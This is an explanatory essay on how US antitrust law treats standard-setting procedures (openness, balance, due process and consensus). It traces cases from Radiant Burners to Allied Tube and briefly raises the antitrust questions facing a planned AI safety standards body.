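# Openness, balance, due process and consensus as antitrust safeguards in standard setting

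## Why antitrust law looks at how a standard is made

A technical standard is a written specification that many companies follow. It might set the spacing of the pins on a plug, the force a bicycle helmet must withstand, or the way a laboratory measures the fat in milk. In the United States, hundreds of private organizations, called standards bodies, write these standards. Some are old engineering societies, and others are consortia formed by companies that set their own membership terms. The people who know enough to write a standard for a product often work for competing companies that sell it.

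Antitrust law treats agreements among competitors with suspicion. A standards committee is a meeting of rivals who agree on what to sell, but it often does a great deal of good. US courts and enforcement agencies have handled this tension partly by examining how the rivals reached their agreement: who could take part, who held the votes and what happened to objections.

### What standards do, and why rivals write them together

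Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies on standards (OMB, 2016), defines "standard" broadly to include product rules, test methods, definitions of terms and labeling requirements. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics.

*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) sorts standards into three kinds. Measurement standards define units and ways of measuring. Performance standards set a minimum that a product, service or person must meet, often for health or safety. Compatibility standards let one company's product work with another's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, noted in a speech on network industries that most of the antitrust case law on standards concerns quality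 and safety standards.

Each kind of standard works better when rivals write it jointly. A compatibility standard that only one company follows is just a product design. A helmet maker can test its own helmets and publish the scores, but they are of little use to buyers if other makers use different tests. Pitofsky (1998), in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as FTC chairman, lists the gains as safer products, lower production costs, parts that interconnect, and cheaper information for buyers. In *Competition Concerns When Patents Are Incorporated into Collaboratively Set Standards*, the Department of Justice likewise says standards make products cheaper to produce and networks such as the internet more valuable.

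Early standards bodies also had a practical reason to include their customers, because they had no legal power to make anyone comply. American railway companies and steelmakers at first backed different standards for the same track, each through its own engineering society. In 1898 the International Association for Testing Materials adopted a policy of splitting its technical committees almost equally between producers and consumers (then generally industrial buyers such as railways). According to Baron and colleagues, balance began as a way to get people to use the standard, and antitrust lawyers took an interest in it later.

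### The Sherman Act

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Violating it is a felony. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

The Supreme Court decided long ago that Section 1 prohibits only unreasonable restraints of trade. Read literally, the section would outlaw ordinary business, since even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense, as the FTC notes in an older guide to the antitrust laws. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

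Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without examining their effects. The FTC lists price fixing, market division and bid rigging as almost always illegal. Companies that fixed a price can't defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The FTC says this involves looking at the nature of the agreement, the harm it could cause, and whether the companies reasonably needed it to get the benefits.

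The choice of method matters a great deal to defendants, because they can explain why they made the agreement under the rule of reason, while in a per se case the plaintiff has little to prove beyond the agreement's existence.

Courts normally judge standard setting under the rule of reason. *Cooperative Standard Setting*, a chapter of the *Handbook on the Antitrust Aspects of Standard Setting*, gives one exception, the "naked" restraint, which has no real purpose beyond suppressing competition. Putting such a restraint in an industry code doesn't make it legal. The National Association of Broadcasters had a code that barred advertisers from promoting more than one product in a 30-second television commercial. A federal court held in 1982 that this rule was illegal per se because it necessarily raised both the demand for commercial time and its price.

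The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and injured private parties can all bring cases over standards. Private parties have a strong incentive to sue because the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024) lets a successful plaintiff recover "threefold the damages" (known as treble damages) plus a reasonable attorney's fee.

Companies that want some reassurance beforehand can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter doesn't bind a court. There is little general guidance at the moment. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they requested views on a replacement, and CCIA, a trade group, complained of the gap in its response, *Comments of the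 Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026). The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### One heater, two harms

Suppose five companies make nearly all the portable electric heaters sold in the country, and together they write a safety standard for the heaters. The standard is voluntary, but stores won't stock a heater without its mark, and some cities have written it into their fire codes.

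Buyers start asking for a heater they can switch on from a phone. None of the five manufacturers wants to pay to develop one, but each worries that another will. So they add a clause to the standard requiring that every heater be started by pressing a button on the heater itself, and they cite the risk of fire as the reason. Now none of them has to compete on the feature, and buyers can't get it from anyone. The handbook calls an antitrust claim of this kind collusion.

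Then a sixth company enters the market with a cheaper heater. Every heater has to shut off when it tips over. The five use a mechanical tilt switch for this, and the newcomer uses an electronic sensor that works just as fast. The five vote for a clause requiring "a mechanical tilt switch." The newcomer's heater is as safe as theirs, but no store will carry it, so this time the antitrust claim is exclusion.

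The Supreme Court wrote in *Allied Tube* (1988) that agreeing on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products."

Either clause could have been written in good faith. People do leave laundry drying on heaters in empty rooms, and maybe electronic sensors fail when they fill with dust. A judge can't tell from the text of the standard whether the committee acted in good faith, and she is in no position to run the tests. But she can find out whether the newcomer had a chance to present its data, whether anyone other than the five had a vote, and whether the committee gave a reason. Looking at procedure is useful because it gives a court evidence about a technical judgment the court can't easily make itself.

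A standard-setting group can't settle an antitrust case just by appealing to safety. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. Some lawyers took the decision to mean that safety never counts in a rule of reason case. Pitofsky thought that reading went too far, though he also warned that parties often raise such defenses as a last resort, when they have few other arguments.

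A standard called "voluntary" can still raise antitrust concerns. He sees virtually no antitrust risk when companies merely announce guidelines and don't agree, directly or indirectly, to follow them. The risk rises once they enforce the guidelines together. A standards body can also gain market power indirectly when governments write its standard into law, as the cities did with the heaters.

### The norms and the abuses they aim at

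Openness means that anyone directly and materially affected by a standard can take part, without unreasonable cost or membership conditions. It is meant to prevent a closed group from writing the standard. Without it, the heater newcomer might not learn of the tilt-switch clause until the standard came out, or might face a joining fee that the five can afford and it can't.

Under openness alone, a newcomer could attend the meeting and still lose five votes to one. Balance therefore requires that no single interest category hold enough seats to control the decision. An interest category is the class a voter belongs to, such as producer, user or general interest. Balance is meant to prevent two abuses that FTC staff named in a 1978 report. In "dominant firm control," one firm or group of firms manipulates the process to gain an unfair advantage. In "general industry control," the industry as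 a whole outweighs everyone else. A related term, dominance, means the use of superior strength by any category, person or organization to prevent fair consideration of other views.

Balance is also the strongest safeguard against collusion. The newcomer may be happy with the ban on phone-controlled heaters, since it saves the newcomer money too. Buyers and retailers are more likely to object, but their objections count for little unless they have votes. But balance is also the vaguest norm. Baron and colleagues find no generally accepted definition of it, and standards bodies apply it in sharply different ways.

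Due process here means the right to state a position, have it considered and appeal, not the constitutional guarantee. OMB says this includes published procedures, adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections, and an impartial way to resolve conflicts. These protections are meant to stop a committee from accepting the newcomer's sensor data and never looking at it. An appeal puts the complaint before someone impartial. Pitofsky adds that a hearing can catch a plain mistake of fact, that having to give reasons in advance encourages good faith, and that the record helps a court if the dispute is litigated.

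Consensus means general agreement, short of unanimity, after the participants have considered objections. It guards against a bare majority pushing a standard through over serious opposition. Requiring unanimity, however, would allow any one of the five heater makers to veto a standard that let the sensor in.

The Supreme Court suggested in *Allied Tube* that members may escape liability for a standard's exclusionary effect if the standard rests on objective expert judgment and the procedures keep interested members from biasing it. But neither good nor poor procedure decides a case by itself. Pitofsky called process "not dispositive," while noting that courts keep examining it and that the cases ending in liability had involved serious abuses. He also observed that companies that sue after failing to win certification almost always lose, especially if they can still sell without it. The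 heater newcomer has a better case than most because it can't sell without certification.

### Three questions people run together

A standards body with good procedures may get several different things for them, and a different text governs each.

The procedure used to make a standard can affect its official status. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization that accredits more than 200 standards bodies, decides under its own Essential Requirements whether a document becomes an American National Standard. OMB Circular A-119 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, meaning those made by a process with the attributes just described, instead of government-written standards unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Agencies may use other private standards where no suitable voluntary consensus standard exists. OMB describes the Circular's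 purpose as improving the internal management of the executive branch. That purpose does not give a heater company a defense to an antitrust suit.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 (SDOAA) protects a standards *body* if its procedures qualify. Under the Act's definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, those procedures must incorporate openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus, consistent with the Circular as it stood in 1998. Courts may not treat a qualifying body's standards development work as illegal per se. If the body has also notified the federal agencies of that work, a plaintiff who wins a covered claim against it recovers actual damages instead of triple damages. The protection does not cover price fixing or dividing up markets.

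Section 1 and the court decisions under it still determine whether the procedure shields the *members*. In the SDOAA, Congress excluded participants from the definition of a protected body and added that nothing in the Act alters their antitrust treatment. Its findings help explain why it treated standards bodies and their members differently. The heater makers stand to benefit from antitrust violations in a standards committee, but Congress found that standards bodies don't and have limited money to defend lawsuits.

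If the newcomer proves that the tilt-switch clause cost it $4 million, and the body had properly filed its notice, the claim against the body is worth $4 million plus interest and legal costs, while the claim against the five makers is worth $12 million plus legal costs. A good rulebook may help the makers persuade the court that they acted reasonably, but it doesn't limit the damages they owe if they fail.

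The few companies that must follow some AI safety standards are now writing them. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to proceed without government oversight. Can such a process meet the norms of openness, balance, due process and consensus, and what do its members risk if it can't?

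## Early cases and the Federal Trade Commission's failed rule, 1961 to 1985

The Sherman Act contains no rule about hearings, votes or appeals. Procedure came into antitrust law through lawsuits, mostly by small companies that had lost something they needed to stay in business. The FTC began an unsuccessful attempt to regulate standards bodies directly in the late 1970s.

### A gas burner without a seal

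Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, a trade association, tested burners in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on the ones that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice and got no seal either time. It then sued the association and ten of its members, including pipeline companies, gas distributors and rival burner makers.

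In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), Radiant Burners alleged that the association's tests did not rest on "objective standards" and that Radiant Burners' competitors influenced them. As a result, it alleged, the association could approve or reject a burner as it pleased. The company also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas to any of its burners without the association's seal, which would make those burners useless to homeowners however well they worked.

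The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. The court of appeals agreed, reasoning that the company had to show harm to the public at large and hadn't alleged that total burner sales had fallen or that buyers had lost a superior product. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, allowing the case to go forward.

The Court took the allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, and never decided whether anyone had rigged the tests. Its decision rested on the utilities' joint refusal to supply gas for burners without the seal. Biased testing might explain why the burner had no seal, but the refusal shut it out of the market. If customers had been free to ignore the seal, Radiant Burners would have had a much weaker case.

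### The stock exchange that gave no reasons

The Court had far more to say about procedure two years later, in a case about telephone wires.

Harold Silver, who was not a member of the New York Stock Exchange, ran two small securities firms in Dallas. Stocks that weren't listed on an exchange had no central trading place, so dealers learned current prices by talking to each other throughout the day, and private wires let them reach each other instantly. One of Silver's firms arranged wires to ten Exchange members, and the Exchange temporarily approved them in the summer of 1958. In February 1959, without warning Silver, it ordered its members to disconnect them. Silver telephoned, wrote letters and finally traveled to New York to ask why, but the Exchange told him that it didn't disclose its reasons. According to Silver's side, one of the firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank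 drastically.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority agreed that the Exchange's conduct would be illegal per se in an ordinary industry as a group boycott, meaning an agreement among firms to cut off another firm. But in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress had required exchanges to police their own members, which could include keeping them away from disreputable dealers. This duty gave the Exchange a possible defense that few other groups of competitors have.

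The defense failed because of how the Exchange had treated Silver. The 1934 Act contained no express antitrust exemption, and the Court would infer one only as far as necessary to make the Act work. The Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review individual decisions like this one, so if antitrust courts stayed out, nobody would. The Act's purposes also did not require cutting off a dealer in secret. By refusing Silver's repeated requests for an explanation and a hearing, the Exchange had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, and without that authority its action was a boycott. Most of the reasons for the decision came out before trial, but the Court declined to consider whether they were sound.

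The U.S. Supreme Court valued a hearing for much the same practical reasons that Pitofsky later gave. The Exchange had little reason to object to the burden, since its constitution already guaranteed notice and a hearing to any member accused of breaking its rules.

Justice Stewart dissented. He read the majority opinion to mean that a swindler cut off without a hearing could sue the Exchange and collect triple damages, even if the Exchange had conclusive proof of the swindling. He would have protected anything an exchange did in good faith to carry out its statutory duty.

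The majority gave a partial answer in a footnote, saying that nobody can reliably reconstruct, years later, how a hearing would have come out. That is a good reason not to let a defendant excuse the lack of a hearing by proving later that its decision was justified, but a weaker reason to award triple damages to a proven swindler. Stewart was right that courts in antitrust cases normally judge an agreement by its effect on competition, not by how fairly the parties to it behaved.

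Standards bodies had reason to pay attention to *Silver*, though it fits them imperfectly. The Court wrote that the antitrust laws do not themselves require notice and a hearing. The hearing mattered because the Exchange needed the 1934 Act to protect it from antitrust liability, and it had to act fairly to get that protection. An association that tests gas burners has no such statute to rely on. A federal appeals court later read the case more broadly, roughly to mean that private groups with power over a market must treat outsiders fairly or face near-automatic liability, and the Supreme Court corrected that reading in 1985.

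### A question and answer from the same hand

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that publishes engineering codes. By the early 1980s it had more than 90,000 members and more than 400 codes and standards, and 46 states had adopted its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. One paragraph of that code required every heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel when the water gets too low, because the boiler can otherwise overheat or explode.

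McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. Its device used a floating bulb that fell with the water. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling a fixed probe instead. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so the level can seem to drop below a probe for a moment even when the boiler has plenty of water. Hydrolevel therefore built in a short time delay. In early 1971 it won over the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, a longtime McDonnell & Miller customer.

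According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. The conglomerate ITT controlled the insurer and acquired McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer.

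Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter and sent it to ASME. An ASME employee, following routine, passed it to Hardin, the chairman of the responsible subcommittee. Under the rules, Hardin could answer without showing the letter to the rest of the subcommittee as long as he treated the answer as an "unofficial communication," so he answered a question he had helped to write. The employee signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on ASME stationery on April 29, 1971.

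Hardin answered that a cutoff must work "immediately and positively" once the water reached the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, and that with a time delay there could be no assurance that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level. This doesn't follow, because an installer can mount the probe somewhat higher so that the delay runs out before the water gets that low.

McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the ASME code. Hydrolevel found out months later, from a former customer, and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee took up the complaint, James had become its chairman. The subcommittee voted to confirm the main point of the first answer. In June 1972 the full committee told Hydrolevel that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but it added a warning paragraph that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary.

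Two years later, an article in the *Wall Street Journal* prompted ASME to investigate itself. Its investigators never discovered James's part in the original letter, concluded that everyone had acted properly, and commended James for his forthrightness. His role became public only in March 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee examining industrial standards. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

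### Who pays for a disloyal volunteer

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the court entered a judgment of more than $7 million against it. The court of appeals upheld the finding of liability but thought the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation.

ASME argued in the Supreme Court that it should not be liable for the acts of volunteers who had used it for their own ends. It proposed that a society should be liable only if it had ratified its agents' acts or the agents had meant to benefit it. Five justices rejected both limits. They reasoned that a ratification rule would reward a society for knowing as little as possible about its committees, and that Hydrolevel lost the same customers whether or not Hardin meant to benefit ASME.

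The majority instead applied apparent authority, a rule from agency law that makes an organization responsible for what its agent does with the power outsiders reasonably believe the agent has. Hardin's letter hurt Hydrolevel because it came from ASME, and ASME was in the best position to prevent another like it. As evidence of this, the U.S. Supreme Court could point to ASME's practice, begun after the affair, of publishing its written technical inquiries and the answers. Reviewing the answers for publication had turned up several technical errors.

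Justice Powell, joined by two other justices, raised serious objections in dissent. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and a dishonest answer to one of them had exposed it to a judgment large enough to destroy many nonprofits. The companies that stood to profit had paid a fraction of that amount. Powell feared that societies would protect themselves by refusing to answer questions. He also thought the new theory unnecessary, because the jury had already found ASME liable on traditional grounds, under instructions more favorable to ASME. Congress has since addressed part of his concern by limiting damages in the SDOAA.

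The holding has limits. The majority noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation of the code with reasonable support in health or safety, so a society that misreads its code in good faith is in a different position.

Conflicts of interest are normal among volunteers who set standards. The majority thought that most of ASME's officials served without concern for their employers' interests. But in November 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on, praising his skill at influencing code-making bodies to "legislate" in the company's favor. The executive called this "a planned strategy" and credited it with helping the company reach a market share above 70%.

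Balance on the committee that wrote the code wouldn't have prevented any of this, because there was no vote. The weakness was that one person could interpret the code once it was finished. A second reader with no stake in the answer might have caught the faulty logic, and a recusal rule would have kept Hardin from answering his own letter. A right of appeal is of little use if the people complained about help decide it. Hydrolevel eventually got a form of appeal, but it went first to a subcommittee chaired by James.

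### The rule the FTC never issued

In December 1978, while Hydrolevel's suit was still in the courts, the FTC proposed a rule on standards and certification. Certification means checking a product against a standard and vouching for it, as the American Gas Association did with its seal. A National Bureau of Standards study that considered the proposal's likely effects found that at least 100 organizations ran certification programs, and the gas association was among the best known.

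The proposal responded to complaints like those of Radiant Burners and Hydrolevel. The FTC's staff aimed it at the two abuses they named that year, control by one firm and control by a whole industry. The proposed rule listed specific practices in standards work and declared them both unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. This would have been a big change, because courts examine a committee's procedure after someone has been hurt and can afford to sue. Under the rule, every standards body would have known in advance what it could not do.

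The FTC's proposed rule relied on two separate legal powers, one over unfair or deceptive practices and the other over unfair methods of competition. In May 1980 Congress barred the agency from using the first to make rules about standards and certification, and the U.S. Code's *Subchapter I—Federal Trade Commission* still contains that bar. Congress left alone the FTC's claimed power to make rules against unfair methods of competition. But the legislators who negotiated the final bill urged the agency to consider voluntary guidelines and to avoid duplicating other agencies' work, pointing to the first version of OMB Circular A-119.

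The FTC didn't give up immediately. In *Procedures for Standards and Certification Rulemaking*, Schroeder (1981) told participants on the agency's behalf that it already had 1,200 written comments and the testimony of 200 witnesses. The agency would continue under its remaining power and reopen the record for evidence on whether the Circular had already solved the problem. It had not yet decided whether a rule was necessary or whether the evidence supported one. Evidence that a practice misled consumers could no longer support a rule by itself, so the staff had to search the huge record for harm to competition.

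The staff report was due in July 1981 but came out in 1983, and no rule followed. By then the proposal had lost half its legal basis, and Congress had given the agency a defensible reason to leave the matter to OMB.

The rule failed even though the staff had found substantial problems with standard setting. Gellhorn, a law professor at George Mason University, cites the 1983 report in his outline *Standard-Setting* for the point that standards often exclude newcomers and block rivals' innovations. He gives the example of highway drains, for which Europe used almost entirely plastic pipe and the United States mainly concrete. He blames the difference on the main American standards groups, which did not certify plastic.

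Gellhorn wanted the FTC to try again with a much harsher rule that would bar companies with an economic interest from voting on standards or even sitting on the committees as nonvoting members. He had little faith in consensus and balance. Standards bodies typically require more than a simple majority, and some let a single written objection send a draft back for reconsideration. These rules protect a newcomer when rivals want to ban its product, but they also help incumbents block changes the newcomer needs to an existing standard. Balanced membership doesn't solve this if a minority can block the change.

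This is a problem for the norms, and I don't think redrafting the voting rules can remove it, because any threshold high enough to protect objectors also protects incumbents who object.

Gellhorn's own remedy has a drawback too, because it would have kept James and Hardin off the boiler subcommittee, along with many of the people who knew the most about boilers. It is also less likely to survive a court challenge now. Gellhorn expected judges to defer to the FTC's reading of its own statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

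### Northwest Wholesale and what it left of *Silver*

Without a federal rule, the law on procedure still depended on how courts interpreted the earlier cases. In 1985 the Supreme Court had to decide how broadly *Silver* applied.

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest. It sold to members and nonmembers at the same price, but returned its profits to members as a yearly rebate. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific Stationery, which had belonged for 20 years, without giving it notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific thought it was expelled because the other members resented its wholesale business. Northwest said the reason was that Pacific had broken a bylaw requiring members to report changes of ownership. Pacific had received only about $10,000 in rebates that year, on total sales of about $7.6 million.

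The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Pacific. It read *Silver* to mean that when Congress has authorized a group to regulate itself, the group's conduct is judged under the rule of reason only if the group provides fair procedures. The court found such an authorization in a statute on price discrimination. Since Northwest had provided no procedures, the court held the expulsion illegal per se.

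In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The price discrimination statute gave cooperatives a narrow protection for their rebates and no mandate to regulate anyone, so there was no broader antitrust exemption that fair procedure could secure. More generally, the Court held that procedure cannot save an exclusion that is illegal per se, and that a lack of procedure cannot make a lawful exclusion illegal per se, because the antitrust laws "do not themselves impose on joint ventures a requirement of process."

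The Court would not presume that an expulsion harmed competition unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something firms needed to compete. Pacific had focused on the lack of a hearing and had shown neither. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court for review under the rule of reason, which the trial court had already applied in ruling for Northwest.

*Silver* itself had disclaimed any general requirement of a hearing, so the Court was mostly rejecting the appeals court's expansion of that case. The Court kept *Silver* and *Radiant Burners* as examples of boycotts that deserved per se treatment, because the victims had lost access to the Exchange's members in *Silver* and a necessary certification in *Radiant Burners*. The ruling still hurt plaintiffs considerably in practice, because an excluded company could no longer hope to win by proving only that it had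 been denied a hearing. It had to prove that the exclusion mattered in the market, which is slower and more expensive. Pitofsky observed in 1998 that many courts had focused on competitive effects ever since.

Procedure still seems to count when a court applies the rule of reason, even though the Court wrote that missing safeguards "can in no sense determine the antitrust analysis." The Court was answering a claim that missing procedure was enough by itself, and evidence can inform a decision without determining it. Three years later, in *Allied Tube*, the Court treated safeguards against bias as part of the case for giving standard setting more lenient treatment.

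To win, the heater company shut out by the tilt-switch clause would first have to prove that it couldn't sell without the mark. After that, the refusal to look at its sensor data would help to show that the five manufacturers had acted to keep out a competitor, not to prevent fires.

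## Allied Tube, 1988: the packed vote on plastic conduit

Conduit is the tubing that carries electric wires through a building's walls, floors and ceilings. In 1980 almost all the conduit sold in the United States was steel, and Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest producer. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, was starting to sell a plastic version made of polyvinyl chloride (PVC). Carlon said its conduit was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. But PVC can burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes, and nobody at the later trial disputed that this concern had a scientific basis.

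To sell its conduit widely, Carlon needed the approval of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body that revises the National Electrical Code every three years. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), many state and local governments adopted the Code into law with little or no change. Testing laboratories normally wouldn't list a product that didn't meet the Code, and many insurers and electrical inspectors wouldn't accept one.

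### 230 new members

Judge Lumbard (1987), writing for the federal appeals court in New York in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, described NFPA's elaborate procedure for changing the Code. A proposal went to a panel of technical experts, on which no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats. If the panel approved it, NFPA's members could comment, and the panel then considered it again. Finally, the members present at the annual meeting decided by a simple majority vote. The losing side could appeal to NFPA's Standards Council and then to its Board of Directors.

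Carlon submitted its proposal in September 1978. The panel turned it down at first, but approved it in December 1979 after Carlon did more fact-finding and demonstrated the product in the field. The only remaining step was the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980.

In January and February the steel conduit makers met through their trade association and agreed to bring as many voters to Boston as they could. NFPA had more than 31,500 members, but only those who attended could vote, and new members became eligible after 30 days. Allied signed up 155 people, including executives, sales agents, the agents' employees, workers from two divisions that didn't sell electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The steel group as a whole recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships, registration and expenses.

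Allied gave its recruits boxed lunches and a seating plan. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. Few had the documents they needed to follow the debate, and none spoke in it. After an inconclusive voice vote, the members stood to be counted and sent the PVC proposal back to the panel by 394 to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other voters favored the proposal by 390 to 164.

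Carlon had learned only in mid-April that the rules allowed such a motion from the floor. By then it was too late to sign up its own voters, but it sought support from the plastics industry, fire marshals and other existing members.

Carlon appealed. The Board of Directors found that the steel group had circumvented NFPA's rules but hadn't violated them, and it denied the appeal. Carlon also asked for a temporary amendment to the Code, but NFPA refused because it didn't consider the matter urgent enough. NFPA allowed PVC conduit in the 1984 Code, but only for buildings under three stories, and dropped the height limit in the 1987 edition.

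### Whether a code meeting counts as politics

Indian Head sued Allied and NFPA in October 1981 and dropped NFPA before trial. Allied conceded that it had agreed with other steel companies to keep PVC conduit out of the Code and that it had a financial interest in doing so. The jury, which applied the rule of reason, found that Allied had broken none of NFPA's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had "subverted" the consensus process, harmed competition and restrained trade unreasonably. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, or $11.4 million after trebling.

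The award covered only the sales Carlon lost because its product lacked the Code's approval, not those it lost because governments had written the Code into law. The distinction matters because, under the *Noerr* doctrine, competitors don't face antitrust liability for jointly asking the government for a law that hurts a rival. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1961 in a case about railroads that ran a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers.

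The trial judge thought NFPA was so much like a legislature that the *Noerr* doctrine protected Allied, and he set the verdict aside. The appeals court restored it in 1987, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two in June 1988. The majority reasoned that no government had given NFPA official authority and that some of its voters had a financial interest in restraining trade. Allied had also organized the votes that made the decision, rather than just trying to persuade an independent decision-maker. The Court held that a company with an economic interest in the outcome has no *Noerr* immunity when it exercises decision-making power over a standard in an association of market participants, at least for the harm the standard does in the market by its own force.

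The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had urged a similar result in their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, submitted to the appeals court in October 1986. They argued that the right to petition the government doesn't extend to lobbying a private association of manufacturers, users and inspectors, and pointed out that Allied had argued the same thing in an earlier Illinois case, when immunity would have helped its opponent. They also said that a company that gives a standards body accurate information about the dangers of a rival's product generally doesn't risk antitrust liability. But they took no position on whether Allied had violated the Sherman Act, so the brief is poor evidence of what procedures they thought a standards body must have.

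The Supreme Court had agreed to consider whether Allied's conduct was illegal if *Noerr* gave no protection, but it dropped the question in a footnote. The finding of liability therefore rests on the jury's verdict and Lumbard's opinion. Later courts and lawyers often quote the Supreme Court's remarks about procedure, but those remarks come from a decision about immunity.

### Expert judgment and protection from bias

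The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that members of standards bodies often stand to gain by restraining competition, and that courts have long examined their work for that reason. But it said private safety standards can greatly benefit competition if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and if the procedures keep members with an interest in stifling competition from biasing the process. Most lower courts, it said, had applied the rule of reason to standards because of these potential benefits.

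The Court asked for both expert judgment and protection from bias. A fair vote by people without expertise in wiring would not be enough, and neither would a sound technical conclusion from a rigged committee. Even if a body had both, courts would still weigh the harms and benefits of its standard rather than grant it immunity. The Court added in a footnote, citing *Radiant Burners*, that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than those who only agree on one.

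According to the transcript of oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Justice Scalia asked why antitrust law should care how a committee reached its decision. He said the effect of keeping PVC out of the Code is either reasonable or unreasonable, whatever tactics produced it. Indian Head's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, answered that every standard keeps some products out, and that courts accept this harm because a standard based on merit gives buyers useful information, which a vote that ignores the merits does not.

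Yerman's answer explains much of the case law, but it fits these facts less well. There was real evidence that PVC conduit was dangerous, and NFPA went on restricting it in taller buildings until 1987. Allied argued that this evidence supported the result. Lumbard replied that the "objective validity" of a restraint had never been a defense, and he relied on a 1927 price-fixing case. That case is an awkward precedent under the rule of reason, because price fixing is illegal per se. The Supreme Court's wording a year later gives expert judgment more weight. Allied would still have lost under that wording, because the experts on the panel had approved PVC conduit and the voters who decided the result had no apparent basis for their own judgment.

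### Following the rules isn't enough

Allied had followed all of NFPA's rules. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this alone did not make its conduct lawful under antitrust law, because a standard's benefits depend on safeguards strong enough to keep interested members from biasing the process. An association, the Court wrote, "cannot validate the anticompetitive activities of its members simply by adopting rules" that lack such safeguards.

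A hypothetical from oral argument shows the reason most clearly. If NFPA had adopted a rule giving the steel conduit makers a veto over changes to the Code, they could have blocked PVC without breaking any rules. Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, conceded that *Noerr* wouldn't protect them in that case, and the Court cited his concession. A standards body in which only competing producers vote is close to that hypothetical, because its rules give the producers as a group the same power.

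The Court didn't specify how many votes one interest may hold, what share of the votes a standard needs or what an appeal must offer. It also didn't hold that weak procedure by itself violates the Sherman Act, an idea it had rejected three years earlier in *Northwest Wholesale*. The jury had separately found that Allied's actions harmed competition. The majority called the case "close to the line" and warned that the result depended on its context.

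The line between turning out supporters and packing a meeting is also hard to draw. At the U.S. Supreme Court argument, Scalia asked Yerman about a company that recruits no new members but calls all its friends who already belong and urges them to attend because PVC will hurt business. Yerman thought that was probably legal. He also said there would have been no lawsuit if Allied had normally brought five people and this time brought ten. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that if everything was a question of degree, every such case would have to go to a jury.

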